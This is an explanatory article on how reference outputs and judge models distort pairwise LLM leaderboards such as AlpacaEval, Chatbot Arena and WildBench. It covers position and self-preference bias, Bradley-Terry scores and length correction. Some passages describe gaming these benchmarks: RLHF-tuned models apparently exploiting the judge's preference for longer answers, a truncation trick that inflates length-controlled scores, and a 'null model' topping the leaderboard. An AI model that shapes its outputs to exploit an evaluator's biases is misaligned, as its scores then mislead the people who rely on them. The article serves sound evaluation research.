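# How the choice of reference output and judge model distorts pairwise alignment leaderboards

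## How a pairwise leaderboard turns judgements into a ranking

A pairwise leaderboard ranks language models by having a judge pick the better of two models' answers to the same prompt. Several hundred such picks are combined into a score. On many of these leaderboards, the judge is itself a language model, called the judge model, and one of the two answers always comes from the same system, called the reference model, anchor or baseline. People use the scores to rank both finished products and alignment methods, the training procedures that make a model follow instructions and give answers people like. Changing the reference or the judge can change the order of the same models.

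### Why pairs, and why a model as judge

A program cannot check a travel blog post about Hawaii, one of the writing tasks in the 2023 test set MT-bench, the way it checks the answer to a sum, because many different posts would be good. Marking each post out of ten would require all raters to share the same idea of what a seven is and apply it consistently. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a public website where visitors put a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site uses pairs because a consistent grading standard is hard to set across so many people.

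Votes from that site later showed that people's absolute standards can rise while they go on preferring the same model. Visitors can vote for either answer, a tie, or "both are bad". In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tracked 1.26 million votes on pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed from May 2023 to August 2024. In the fourteen pairs that voters saw often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. But among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024.

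Human votes are slow to collect and cost far more than a judge model's verdicts, so some leaderboards use a judge model instead. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. They also let judges grade single answers, but warned that such grades may miss subtle differences and are likely to shift more than pairwise results when the judge changes. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, put the cost of judging one model on two popular fixed-reference leaderboards at about $10 for AlpacaEval and $20 for Arena-Hard.

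### One comparison, step by step

A pairwise leaderboard needs a set of prompts, a reference model and a judge model. Suppose a prompt asks for a blog post. The model under test writes one and the reference model writes another. The judge model receives the prompt and both posts under neutral labels, and decides which post is better or declares a tie. It then compares them again in the opposite order.

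The second pass guards against position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because it comes first or second. To measure this bias, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each opening question of MT-bench twice, which gave two answers of similar quality. They then showed each pair to three judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65% of the time. Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, did so 24% of the time and favoured the first answer in 75% of cases.

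How much newer judges have improved depends on the measure. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports the net lean of 21 judges, which is how far the first answer's share of wins departs from one half. It ranges from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for the small Qwen 3 8B. But a judge with almost no net lean can still often reverse its verdict when the answers swap places, if its reversals favour first place as often as second. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) counts these reversals on long texts and finds them in 55.6% of pairs for GPT-5.2 on one dataset and 78.7% for GPT-4o-mini on another. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), in which six small judges compared texts that humans had already scored, finds that the problem occurs mostly in close pairs.

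To reduce the effect of answer order, Zheng and colleagues cautiously suggest counting a win only when the judge prefers the same answer in both orders, and a tie otherwise. Choosing one order at random for each prompt needs half as many judge calls, and the effect of order evens out over many prompts. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the model's answer, with ties counted as half. A model with 260 wins, 60 ties and 180 losses over 500 prompts has a win rate of (260 + 30) / 500, or 58%. The leaderboard compares every model with the same reference outputs on the same prompts and ranks the models by win rate.

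Swapping the order of the answers does not correct for a judge that favours particular models. Self-preference is the extra support a judge gives its own answers beyond what their quality earns, and same-family preference is the same extra support for answers from other models in its family. Both are hard to separate from quality, since a strong judge may also write strong answers. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than human voters did, and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one. However, both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Zheng and colleagues left open whether the judges showed self-preference.

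Two models share a lineage if they have the same developer or base model, or if one was trained on the other's outputs. The judge can share a lineage with the reference as well as with the models in the ranking. When Liu and colleagues used an August 2024 version of GPT-4o as judge, the May 2024 version came first of 23 models, ahead of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which human voters ranked higher. That could be bias towards a related model, or a more general difference between the judge's preferences and the voters'.

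### The Bradley-Terry model and the Elo scale

When models meet different opponents, raw win rates mislead, because a model that met weak opponents looks strong. The usual correction is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each competitor one strength score. For a model with score s and an opponent with score r,

P(win) = 1 / (1 + e^(r − s)).

The chance that one model beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. A model with a score of 0.4 beats a model with a score of 0 about 60% of the time. A third model with a score of 1.0 beats the 0.4 model about 65% of the time and the 0 model about 73% of the time. The odds multiply across the ranking. The middle model has odds of 1.49 to 1 against the bottom one, and the top model has odds of 1.82 to 1 against the middle one, so the top model has odds of about 2.7 to 1 against the bottom one. Software fits the scores by searching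 for the set that makes the observed verdicts most probable.

The Elo scale, familiar from chess, expresses the same scores in larger units. It multiplies them by 400/ln 10, or about 173.7, so that a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. The lead of 0.4 becomes about 69 points. Chatbot Arena at first computed true Elo ratings, which update after every game, but dropped them because the result depended heavily on the order of the games, according to *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026). Small leads on this scale mean very little, since a model with an eight-point lead wins 51% of the time. In a sample ranking that LMArena's *Arena-Rank* computes from July 2025 data, the models in fourth to eighth place lie within about eight points of each other, with overlapping confidence intervals.

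Giving each model a single score is a strong assumption because it implies transitivity. If A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A must tend to beat C, by at least the larger of the two margins. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, point out that no set of scores can describe rock-paper-scissors. They also note that Bradley–Terry reduces the 45 pairwise win rates among ten competitors to nine free numbers, which discards information.

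Judgements are intransitive when no single ordering fits them. In the extreme case they form a cycle. In a milder form, the win rate between two models differs from what their other results imply. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) found the milder form in 1.8 million Arena votes, most strongly between closely related models. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, while their results against shared opponents implied 60.3%. Across all pairs of versions of the same model, the log-odds were 1.37 times as large as the scores predicted. This error affected the predicted odds between versions, but correcting it barely changed the order of the leaderboard.

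If the Bradley-Terry model held exactly, every reference would give the same order, apart from chance. The models with scores 0.4 and 1.0 have win rates of 60% and 73% against a reference with score 0, and 7% and 12% against a much stronger reference with score 3. The order stays the same, but the gap shrinks from 13 percentage points to 5. Changing the reference can therefore reorder models only where the one-score assumption fails, or where the gap is small enough for noise to reverse the order.

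### Three designs

A fixed-reference leaderboard compares every model with the same reference and scores each by its win rate. AlpacaEval works this way, with a reference and a judge that both come from OpenAI. A round robin compares every model with every other, which takes 190 pairings for 20 models. A third design samples only some of the pairs and fits Bradley-Terry scores to the results. It needs a chain of comparisons that links every model to every other. Chatbot Arena uses this design, with people instead of a judge model.

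### Checking a leaderboard against human votes

Developers of automatic leaderboards usually defend them by showing that they reproduce the human ranking on Chatbot Arena. (The site later became LMArena and is now Arena.) One measure of agreement is Kendall's tau. Take every pair of models, count the pairs that both rankings put in the same order (C) and the pairs they put in opposite orders (D), and divide the difference by the number of pairs:

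tau = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2).

Kendall's tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. Four models form six pairs, so if the rankings disagree on one pair, tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Spearman's correlation compares the models' positions in the two lists and usually gives a higher number for the same data.

AlpacaEval's developers reported a Spearman correlation of 0.98 between its ranking and Arena's. In 2025, Liu and colleagues repeated the check on 23 models, using an Arena ranking that adjusts for style. They got 0.746 for the version of AlpacaEval that corrects for answer length and 0.905 for Arena-Hard. They suspect that the stronger models in their set are harder to tell apart. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* lists Kendall's tau with the human ranking for a dozen choices of reference model, and none exceeds 0.54.

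Arena has known limitations as a benchmark. Chiang and colleagues themselves expected its voters to be mostly hobbyists and researchers, and their study looked at helpfulness but not safety. When they had experts relabel a sample of battles, the experts agreed with the crowd on 72% to 83% of them and with each other on 79% to 90%. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the gap to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

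The harsher criticism concerns how the site is run. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4, and that some developers were allowed to publish only their best result and withhold the rest. Choosing the best of several noisy scores inflates the score even when the models are equally good. When the team entered two identical copies of one model, they scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The team also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, and that the site had retired 205 of 243 models without notice. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

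The April 2026 rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* still allow private testing of model variants. Arena now marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release, which should remove much of the advantage of choosing a variant that scored well by luck. It also promises to reweight the data for uneven sampling. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) shows that the top places can also depend on very few votes, and neither rule helps with that. Liu and colleagues write that Arena is not a true gold standard but, like most of the field, use it anyway for lack of anything better.

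### What it means to rank alignment methods

Arena mostly compares models that differ in size, age and developer, whereas studies of alignment methods compare models that are nearly identical. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026), a typical example, starts from a base model such as Llama 3 8B, already tuned to hold a conversation, and trains copies of it on one dataset of preferred and rejected answers, varying only the training objective. One objective is direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The others, such as IPO, KTO and SimPO, are variants of DPO or alternatives to it. The paper then compares each copy's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's on AlpacaEval 2 and with an older GPT-4's on Arena-Hard. Other studies keep the objective fixed and vary the data.

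The gaps between such copies are small. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026), the new method, CPO, has a win rate of 25.15% on AlpacaEval 2, against 24.60% for DPO. That is a difference of four or five prompts out of 805, while the sampling error of each win rate is roughly 1.5 points if each prompt is treated as an independent win or loss. Some of that error cancels in the comparison because both models answer the same prompts. *AdaDPO* (2026) reports that its method scores above DPO on AlpacaEval 2 but below it on Arena-Hard, 41.5% to 42.9%, and calls the second gap statistically insignificant.

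A high correlation with Arena across a wide range of models is weak evidence that a leaderboard correctly ranks models with similar scores. In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) recomputed Kendall's tau using only pairs of models with similar scores. For length-corrected AlpacaEval, it was 0.87 over all pairs but 0.20 over pairs less than two points apart, about the size of improvement that papers report. They report that more than 90% of recent work on preference optimization uses AlpacaEval as its only evaluation of this kind.

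Whether preference training appears to help at all can depend on the set-up. *LSC-DPO* (2026) re-evaluated the Llama 3 8B models released with the SimPO study on Arena-Hard, using a newer judge, GPT-4.1. Every preference-trained model it tested scored below the model they had all started from.

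## AlpacaEval: a reference and a judge from the same developer

AlpacaEval is a software package and public leaderboard that a Stanford group released in 2023. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, explain that it began as a development metric for Alpaca, the group's instruction-following model. AlpacaEval's 805 prompts come from five earlier datasets and are mostly simple requests, such as "How did US states get their names?"

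### The first version

AlpacaEval's first reference was text-davinci-003 and its default judge was GPT-4, both from OpenAI. The judge saw the evaluated model's answer and the reference answer in random order and picked one. The README in AlpacaEval's package lists win rates of 95.3% for GPT-4, 88.4% for Anthropic's Claude, 70.4% for the open model Vicuna 13B and 26.5% for Alpaca 7B.

The reference is a stored set of answers, and the same model can produce different sets. AlpacaEval's prompts are lightly edited from an earlier Stanford test, AlpacaFarm, which cut answers off at 300 tokens (pieces of words). For AlpacaEval, the developers raised the limit to 2,000 tokens and had text-davinci-003 answer again. They warn that scores on the two tests are not comparable, even for prompts they left unchanged.

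To check the judge, AlpacaEval's developers paid crowd workers to compare about 650 pairs of answers, with four people on each pair. GPT-4 agreed with the majority 69.2% of the time, and one worker agreed with the other three 65.7% of the time. A rule that always picks the longer answer reached 62.2%. The developers also calculated win rates for 22 models from human verdicts and from GPT-4's, and the two sets had a correlation of 0.94. But both the people and GPT-4 compared every model with text-davinci-003, so the check could not show whether a different reference would change the ranking. The developers acknowledge that they never validated the use of win rates against a reference.

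### The switch to GPT-4 Preview

By late 2023 the best models were winning about 95% of comparisons with text-davinci-003, which left little room to tell them apart. On January 3, 2024, the project released AlpacaEval 2.0, which made GPT-4 Preview (11/06), an early version of GPT-4 Turbo, both the new reference and the new judge. The exact version matters enough that *Releases*, the change log of Stanford's tatsu-lab, lists a later bug fix that restored the 11/06 model.

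Version 2.0 also replaced win-or-loss scoring with the probability that the judge assigns to the model's answer. A probability of 70% counts as 0.7 of a win for that prompt.

Scores fell sharply in the new version of AlpacaEval. *What is AlpacaEval?*, a guide by the software company Klu, includes a July 2024 leaderboard in which GPT-4 has 23.6%, Claude 17.0% and Vicuna 13B 5.8%. These three kept their order from the old version. Lower down, Alpaca 7B had led text-davinci-001, an older OpenAI model, by 26.5% to 15.2%. In the new version it has 2.6% against 2.8%, a difference of about two prompts. The project changed the reference, the judge and the scoring together, so it is unclear why Alpaca 7B lost its 11-point lead.

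A table from September 2023 comes closer to isolating the effect of the reference. Xwin-LM, a project that tuned Llama 2 models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), published win rates for nine models on the 805 prompts against three references. The table does not list the judge, which was presumably AlpacaEval's default, GPT-4.

| Model | Win rate against text-davinci-003 | Against ChatGPT | Against GPT-4 |
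|---|---|---|---|
| Xwin-LM-70B | 95.6% | 87.5% | 60.6% |
| GPT-4 | 95.3% | 84.7% | 50.0% |
| WizardLM-70B | 92.9% | 80.2% | 46.7% |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 92.7% | 82.0% | 51.2% |
| Xwin-LM-13B | 91.8% | 81.8% | 55.3% |
| ChatGPT | 89.4% | 50.0% | 16.6% |
| WizardLM-13B | 89.2% | 75.8% | 41.9% |
| Xwin-LM-7B | 87.4% | 76.4% | 47.6% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 81.1% | 64.2% | 30.9% |

Ten of the 36 pairs of models change order between the first column and the last, so Kendall's tau is 0.44. Some of these reversals are probably noise. WizardLM-70B leads Llama-2-70B-Chat by only two prompts against text-davinci-003, but trails it by 4.5 points against GPT-4.

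ChatGPT's fall from sixth place to last is too large for that explanation. Based on the first column, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that ChatGPT would beat GPT-4 on 29% of prompts and Llama-2-13B-Chat would beat it on 18%. They actually won on 17% and 31%. Llama-2-13B-Chat also beat ChatGPT directly, on 64% of prompts, despite doing worse against text-davinci-003. The one-score assumption fails here, and which of the two models ranks higher depends on the reference.

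### Correcting for length

Length may explain part of ChatGPT's fall, since the judge tends to prefer longer answers. Dubois and colleagues measured this effect by comparing new answers from GPT-4 Preview with its own stored answers. Asking the model for as much detail as possible raised its win rate from 50% to 64.3%, while asking it to be concise lowered the rate to 22.9%.

In March 2024 the project made a length-controlled win rate its default score. It estimates how often the judge would prefer a model's answers if they were as long as the reference's. The method fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts, with three terms for the log-odds that a model wins on a given prompt:

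log-odds = θ + φ · tanh(d / s) + ψ · γ.

- θ is the model's general strength relative to the reference.
- d is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the reference's answer to the same prompt, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The coefficient φ measures how much length affects the verdicts on this model. The tanh function flattens out, so that a very large difference in length counts for little more than a large one.
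- γ is the difficulty of the prompt for the reference, and ψ is how strongly this model's results depend on it.

The project first estimates γ for each prompt from all models together. It then fits θ, φ and ψ for each model separately, so adding a new model leaves older scores unchanged. Finally, it sets d to zero, computes each model's chance of winning on each of the 805 prompts and averages the results.

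Suppose a model is exactly as good as the reference but writes answers one standard deviation longer, and its φ is 0.6. The tanh of 1 is 0.76, so length adds 0.46 to the log-odds and the raw win rate is about 61%. Setting d to zero returns the win rate to 50%.

Because d is measured relative to the reference's answer, whether an answer counts as long depends on the reference. The reference answers, stored from GPT-4 Preview, average 2,049 characters. Claude 3 Opus's answers average 1,388, so the correction treats them as short and raises its score. If the reference averaged 1,000 characters, the same answers would count as long, and the correction would probably lower the score. Dubois and colleagues describe the aim of comparing answers at equal length as a simplifying assumption.

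Their leaderboard of March 2024 shows how much the correction could change the order:

| Model | Mean length | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Preview (11/06), the reference | 2,049 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Snorkel's Mistral model, tuned with DPO, best of 16 answers | 2,616 | 34.9% | 30.0% |
| Contextual AI's Mistral model, tuned with KTO | 2,521 | 33.2% | 29.7% |
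| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 1,140 | 15.8% | 30.2% |

Both preference-tuned Mistral models beat Claude 3 Opus and the June 2023 GPT-4 on raw win rate, but rank below them after the correction. The older GPT-4 climbed 20 places on the full leaderboard. Dubois and colleagues found that open models trained with RLHF lost the most places, which is consistent with the idea that these models had exploited the judge's bias toward longer outputs.

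The length correction is incomplete, since GPT-4 Preview's length-controlled score still ranges from 41.9% to 51.6% depending on whether the model is told to be brief or detailed. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) similarly reports that a single Llama 3 8B model, trained with a form of DPO, scored from 23% to 29% depending on the length it was told to aim for. That six-point difference is larger than the gain many new alignment methods achieve over DPO.

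The regression also created a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the reference answer and about as long. The regression then attributed the losses to the answers' short length and raised the win rate from a raw 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on large values of φ lowered it to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw win rate.

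### The correlation of 0.98

The README reports that length control raised the Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.93 to 0.98, while the paper gives the starting figure as 0.94. The correlation is based on 38 models that appear on both leaderboards. The paper's bootstrap test of the improvement gives a p-value of 0.07, which is suggestive but not strong evidence of a real gain.

The correlation also depends on the range of models compared. LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), which introduced the competing Arena-Hard, reported a correlation of 0.908 for length-controlled AlpacaEval on 20 leading models.

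Dubois and colleagues also point out that the fitted regression can predict the leaderboard for any other reference. These predictions use only comparisons with GPT-4 Preview, so they cannot reveal a case like ChatGPT and Llama-2-13B-Chat, where a direct comparison contradicts the results against a shared opponent.

### A judge that grades against its own answers

Since January 2024, AlpacaEval's judge has compared every model's answers with its own. If it favoured its own answers equally in every comparison, every model's log-odds of winning would fall by the same amount and the ranking would not change. The ranking changes if the judge also favours some of the competitors, such as those that learned to write like it.

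AlpacaEval's developers warn at the top of the leaderboard that GPT-4 "may favor models finetuned on its outputs". In the README, they add that judges tend to prefer models similar to themselves, and cite large differences in how GPT-4 and ChatGPT fared depending on whether GPT-4 or Claude was the judge. But elsewhere in the README they write that this is less of a problem than length, because training on the judge's outputs does not seem to affect the win rate as much.

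The paper's main evidence is a small test of three judges on five models, always with GPT-4 Preview as the reference. GPT-4 Preview, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large all ranked the models in the same order, and neither Claude nor Mistral ranked itself first. But the gaps between models varied considerably. Claude 3 Opus led Mistral Large by 7.7 points with GPT-4 Preview as judge, by 15.1 points with itself as judge and by only 2.0 points with Mistral Large as judge, so both models did relatively better when they judged themselves. The five models were far enough apart that the order did not change, but shifts of this size would easily reorder the closely matched models in a study of alignment methods.

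### How alignment research came to rely on it

AlpacaEval suited researchers who train many versions of a model, because a run takes less than three minutes and anyone could submit results to the leaderboard. The change log for early 2024 lists several models named after their training methods, including Conifer-7B-DPO and Mistral-ORPO-Beta. *RainbowPO* (2024), which combines several successors to DPO in one training objective, evaluates on AlpacaEval 2 and cites the rise from 0.93 to 0.98 in its description of the benchmark.

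By the end of 2024, preference-tuned models filled much of the top of the leaderboard. Klu lists a version of Google's Gemma 2 9B, tuned with a DPO variant called WPO, at 76.7% after length control. GPT-4o had led Klu's July table with 57.5%. Klu cautions against reading changes between the two snapshots as gains, since the pools of submissions differ. Even so, a nine-billion-parameter model was unlikely to be a better assistant overall than GPT-4o. More plausibly, its training improved the qualities that raise this judge's scores more than it improved answers in general.

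Researchers were still comparing methods this way in January 2026. Wizwand's *Preference Alignment on AlpacaEval weighted gpt4 turbo 2.0*, which tracks published results, lists scores for DPO and SimPO on the same Llama 3 8B model. SimPO leads by 10.2 points on raw win rate and by 16.0 after length control. SimPO's answers average 1,836 characters, about 200 fewer than the reference's, and length control raises its score by 4.2 points. DPO's answers average 2,041 characters, close to the reference's, and its score falls by 1.6 points. More than a third of SimPO's final lead therefore comes from a correction that depends on how long GPT-4 Preview's answers happened to be.

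SimPO stays ahead of DPO on both measures. Smaller leads, like AdaDPO's over DPO, are less certain. GANPO, a newer method that builds on either objective, adds only 2.2 length-controlled points to SimPO and 1.5 to DPO on the same model.

### Present status

The official leaderboard has not changed since December 27, 2024, according to Klu, and has no models from 2025 or 2026. Its highest entry, at 86.5%, is a "null model" that researchers built to show that the benchmark can be gamed. The developers updated the software later, adding GPT-4.1 as an optional judge in August 2025. OpenTrain AI's *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, a page on the paper and its code, dates the repository's last change to August 9, 2025.

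Scores labelled AlpacaEval can therefore come from different set-ups. EvalScope, another evaluation package, keeps GPT-4 Preview as its default judge but does not support length control. Scores from the GPT-4.1 judge are not comparable with the published leaderboard either, even with the same reference answers.

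## Swapping the reference in human votes, AlpacaEval and WildBench

AlpacaEval's switch to version 2.0 changed several things at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the reference. Xu and colleagues varied only the reference, in tests with human votes from Chatbot Arena, with AlpacaEval, and with WildBench, a leaderboard that has three references. In most of these tests, they compared the resulting ranking with Arena's over all pairs of models and again over only the pairs with nearly equal scores.

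### Pairs with nearly equal scores

The check on close pairs comes from research on automatic summarization. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) pointed out that researchers validate a metric on systems of very different quality, then use it to compare systems that are almost equally good. Their main example was ROUGE, which scores a summary by the words it shares with a human-written one. Over all pairs of systems, ROUGE agreed with human ratings at a Kendall's tau of 0.45 on one dataset and 0.73 on another. Papers reported an average gain of 0.5 ROUGE points, and over pairs no further apart than that, tau was 0.08 and 0.00.

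Xu and colleagues used the same method to show how poorly AlpacaEval ranks models with similar scores, and found large drops on other leaderboards too. In the table, a close pair is two models whose scores differ by less than the gain recent papers typically report.

| Leaderboard | Tau with Arena, all pairs | Typical gain | Tau, close pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 0.869 | 2 points | 0.196 |
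| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 0.815 | 2 points | 0.319 |
| AlpacaEval 1 | 0.583 | 2 points | −0.140 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.773 | 2 points | 0.207 |
| MixEval | 0.808 | 2 points | 0.384 |
| MixEval-Hard | 0.867 | 2 points | 0.076 |
| MT-bench | 0.788 | 0.5 points | 0.349 |

Excluding ties, length-controlled AlpacaEval and Arena order 93% of all model pairs the same way, but only 60% of close pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

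The reference cannot be the only cause of the drop in agreement, because agreement also drops for MixEval and MT-bench, which have no reference model. Some drop is inevitable, since a little noise can reverse the order of two models with nearly the same score. Deutsch and colleagues warned that there may be too few human judgements to tell similar systems apart, in which case a low tau is weak evidence about the metric's quality.

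In *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) limited the effect of noise in the human ranking by keeping only pairs of models whose Arena confidence intervals did not overlap. Agreement still fell sharply for closely ranked models. With GPT-4o as judge on AlpacaEval's prompts, tau was about 0.25 lower for models within roughly 40 Arena points of each other. A 40-point lead means that voters prefer the better model about 56% of the time. Noise in the human ranking therefore does not fully explain the drop.

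The tau values for close pairs are imprecise. Xu and colleagues left out results based on fewer than 15 pairs, but with 15 pairs, reversing one still changes tau by 0.13. For length-controlled AlpacaEval, tau is higher for pairs under one point apart (0.280) than for pairs under two points apart. We would expect the opposite, so chance may play a large part.

### One reference at a time in human votes

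In May 2024, LMSYS, which then ran Chatbot Arena, released more than 55,000 Arena votes covering 64 models for a contest to predict human preferences (LMSYS, 2024). Xu and colleagues used each of the ten models with the most votes as the reference in turn. They kept only the votes that involved that model, ranked its opponents by win rate against it, and compared the result with Arena's official Bradley-Terry ranking.

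| Reference | Votes | Tau with the official ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Instant 1 | 4,136 | 0.583 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 6,165 | 0.575 |
| Vicuna 33B | 3,720 | 0.547 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4,122 | 0.538 |
| Claude 1 | 3,978 | 0.517 |
| Vicuna 13B | 3,448 | 0.501 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 3,545 | 0.497 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023) | 7,083 | 0.470 |
| Claude 2.1 | 5,583 | 0.433 |
| GPT-4 Preview (11/06) | 7,387 | 0.399 |

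GPT-4 Preview, AlpacaEval's reference, is the worst of the ten. A judge model's self-preference cannot be the reason, because people cast all of these votes.

Even the best reference reaches only 0.58, probably in large part because the data are sparse. If GPT-4 Preview's votes were spread evenly over the other 63 models, each pairing would have about 117 votes, and a win rate near 50% would have a sampling error of 4.6 points. For Vicuna 13B, the figures would be 55 votes and 6.8 points. AlpacaEval has 805 verdicts per model, all on the same prompts, while Arena's visitors write their own. Some models may also never have been compared with a given reference, so the ten values of tau may not cover the same models.

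A single reference did much better when Gao and colleagues had complete data. They used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge to rank 18 models that had all answered the same prompts. On AlpacaEval's prompts, the ranking based on every pairing agreed with Arena's at a tau of 0.78, and the ranking based on one reference, the March 2023 GPT-4, agreed at 0.79. On Arena-Hard's prompts, the taus were 0.84 and 0.82. Using a suitable single reference may therefore lose little accuracy over a wide range of models.

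The number of votes does not explain the order of the ten references, though. GPT-4 Preview had the most votes and came last, and three of the four references with the most votes took the bottom three places.

The reference's strength is part of the reason. Suppose two models are 50 Elo points apart and each has 117 votes against the reference. If the reference is midway between them, their expected win rates are 46% and 54%, and they will end up in the wrong order by chance about 14% of the time. If the reference is 250 points above that midpoint, the expected win rates are about 17% and 21%, and the risk of a wrong order rises to about 19%. Reducing that risk to 14% would take roughly 60% more votes.

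But GPT-4 Preview had almost 80% more votes than Claude Instant, the best reference, which should have been enough to compensate, so something else must have contributed. GPT-4 Preview's votes may have been concentrated on the newer models on the site at the same time, leaving very few for the older ones. Or its results may fit a single strength score less well than those of other models. Xu and colleagues did not separate these explanations. One way to start would be to fit Bradley-Terry scores to about 7,000 votes drawn at random from all pairings and see how far that ranking departs from the official one.

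Using more prompts does not always correct for a very strong reference. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, which used judge models, rankings from a single reference agreed with Arena almost as well, on average, as the round-robin ranking did once there were around 600 prompts. The ranking from the strongest reference stayed far below that level of agreement.

Xu and colleagues also divided the 64 models into four tiers of 16 by Arena score. For each reference, they measured how many places the models in each tier moved, on average, from their official rank. References generally gave the most accurate rankings for models about as strong as themselves. GPT-4 Preview gave poor rankings for the lower tiers, but more accurate ones for the top tier than any other reference. If that pattern holds on AlpacaEval, its reference is better suited to comparing leading models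 than to comparing the much weaker 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on which researchers often test alignment methods.

### Why a human judge does not remove the effect

Using people instead of a judge model removes the judge model's biases, but every model is still compared with the same reference. Xu and colleagues illustrate the problem with two models of different quality and a reference far stronger than both. The reference wins on every prompt, so both models have a win rate of zero. Even a perfect judge could not rank them, because it never compares them with each other.

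When the reference is very similar to the models, the two answers are almost equally good, so people have no clear basis for choosing and their votes become close to random. This matters for alignment research, where the models often come from the same base model.

Fixing the reference also discards votes that Bradley-Terry uses. GPT-4 Preview took part in about 13% of the released votes, so the ranking based on it ignores the other 87%, including every direct comparison between two of its opponents. Bakshi and colleagues found in the Arena votes that human preferences do not fit a single scale perfectly, so even unlimited votes against one reference might not reproduce the official order.

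Many of the Arena votes must date from after June 2023, because GPT-4 Preview only came out that November. Xu and colleagues date most of their data to before June, so their reason for expecting to avoid some of the problems critics have raised about Arena's vote collection does not hold.

### Twenty references on AlpacaEval

On AlpacaEval, every model answers all 805 prompts, so sparse data matter much less. Xu and colleagues kept the same prompts and judge and ranked 46 models against each of 20 references, which took about 740,000 verdicts. They grouped the references into tiers by Arena score and averaged the results within each tier.

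| Tier of the reference | References | Tau with Arena, all pairs | Pairs under 2 points apart | Under 5 points | Under 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (strongest) | 5 | 0.745 | 0.123 | 0.221 | 0.424 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.752 | −0.006 | 0.172 | 0.405 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.742 | 0.070 | 0.217 | 0.405 |
| 4 (weakest) | 3 | 0.705 | 0.136 | 0.303 | 0.411 |

The tiers hardly differ over all 1,035 pairs of the 46 models, and the gap between the best and worst tier is about 24 pairs. Individual references vary more, from 0.673 for ChatGLM2 6B, by far the weakest of the twenty, to 0.795 for Yi 34B Chat, a second-tier model.

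Two references with similar values of tau can still produce different rankings. A ranking with a tau of 0.75 orders about 130 pairs of models differently from Arena, and a ranking from another reference with the same tau may differ on a different 130. Switching references could therefore change the order of many models without changing the agreement with Arena.

Xu and colleagues write that GPT-4 Preview is among the twenty references, but they list results for twenty other models. In their check on close pairs, the official leaderboard, which does use GPT-4 Preview as its reference, had a tau of 0.815 on raw win rates, higher than any of the twenty. The two checks may cover different models, so this is only a hint, but it suggests that GPT-4 Preview's last place in the human votes may not carry over to a leaderboard with complete data.

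For pairs under two points apart, no tier has an average tau above 0.136. The tiers are hard to compare on this measure because a two-point gap does not always represent the same difference in strength. Going from 50% to 52% corresponds to about 14 Elo points, while going from 90% to 92% corresponds to about 43. Strong models have win rates near the top of the scale against a weak reference, so some pairs within two points there are not very close in strength. That could be why the weakest tier has the highest tau for pairs under two and under five points apart.

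Xu and colleagues also repeated their measure of how many places models move within each tier. This time the weakest references did best in every tier, even though they had the lowest tau over all pairs. These results are compatible because the first measure covers only the order within a tier, while tau over all pairs also counts mistakes between tiers.

### WildBench's three references

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024) had already used three references in *WildBench*, because they thought a single one could make results noisy and biased. On 1,024 tasks from real conversations with chatbots, the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, compares each model's answers with those of an April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo itself, the mid-range Claude 3 Haiku, and the weaker Llama 2 70B Chat. For each task the judge also receives a checklist of five to ten questions, such as whether an essay has the length the user asked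 for.

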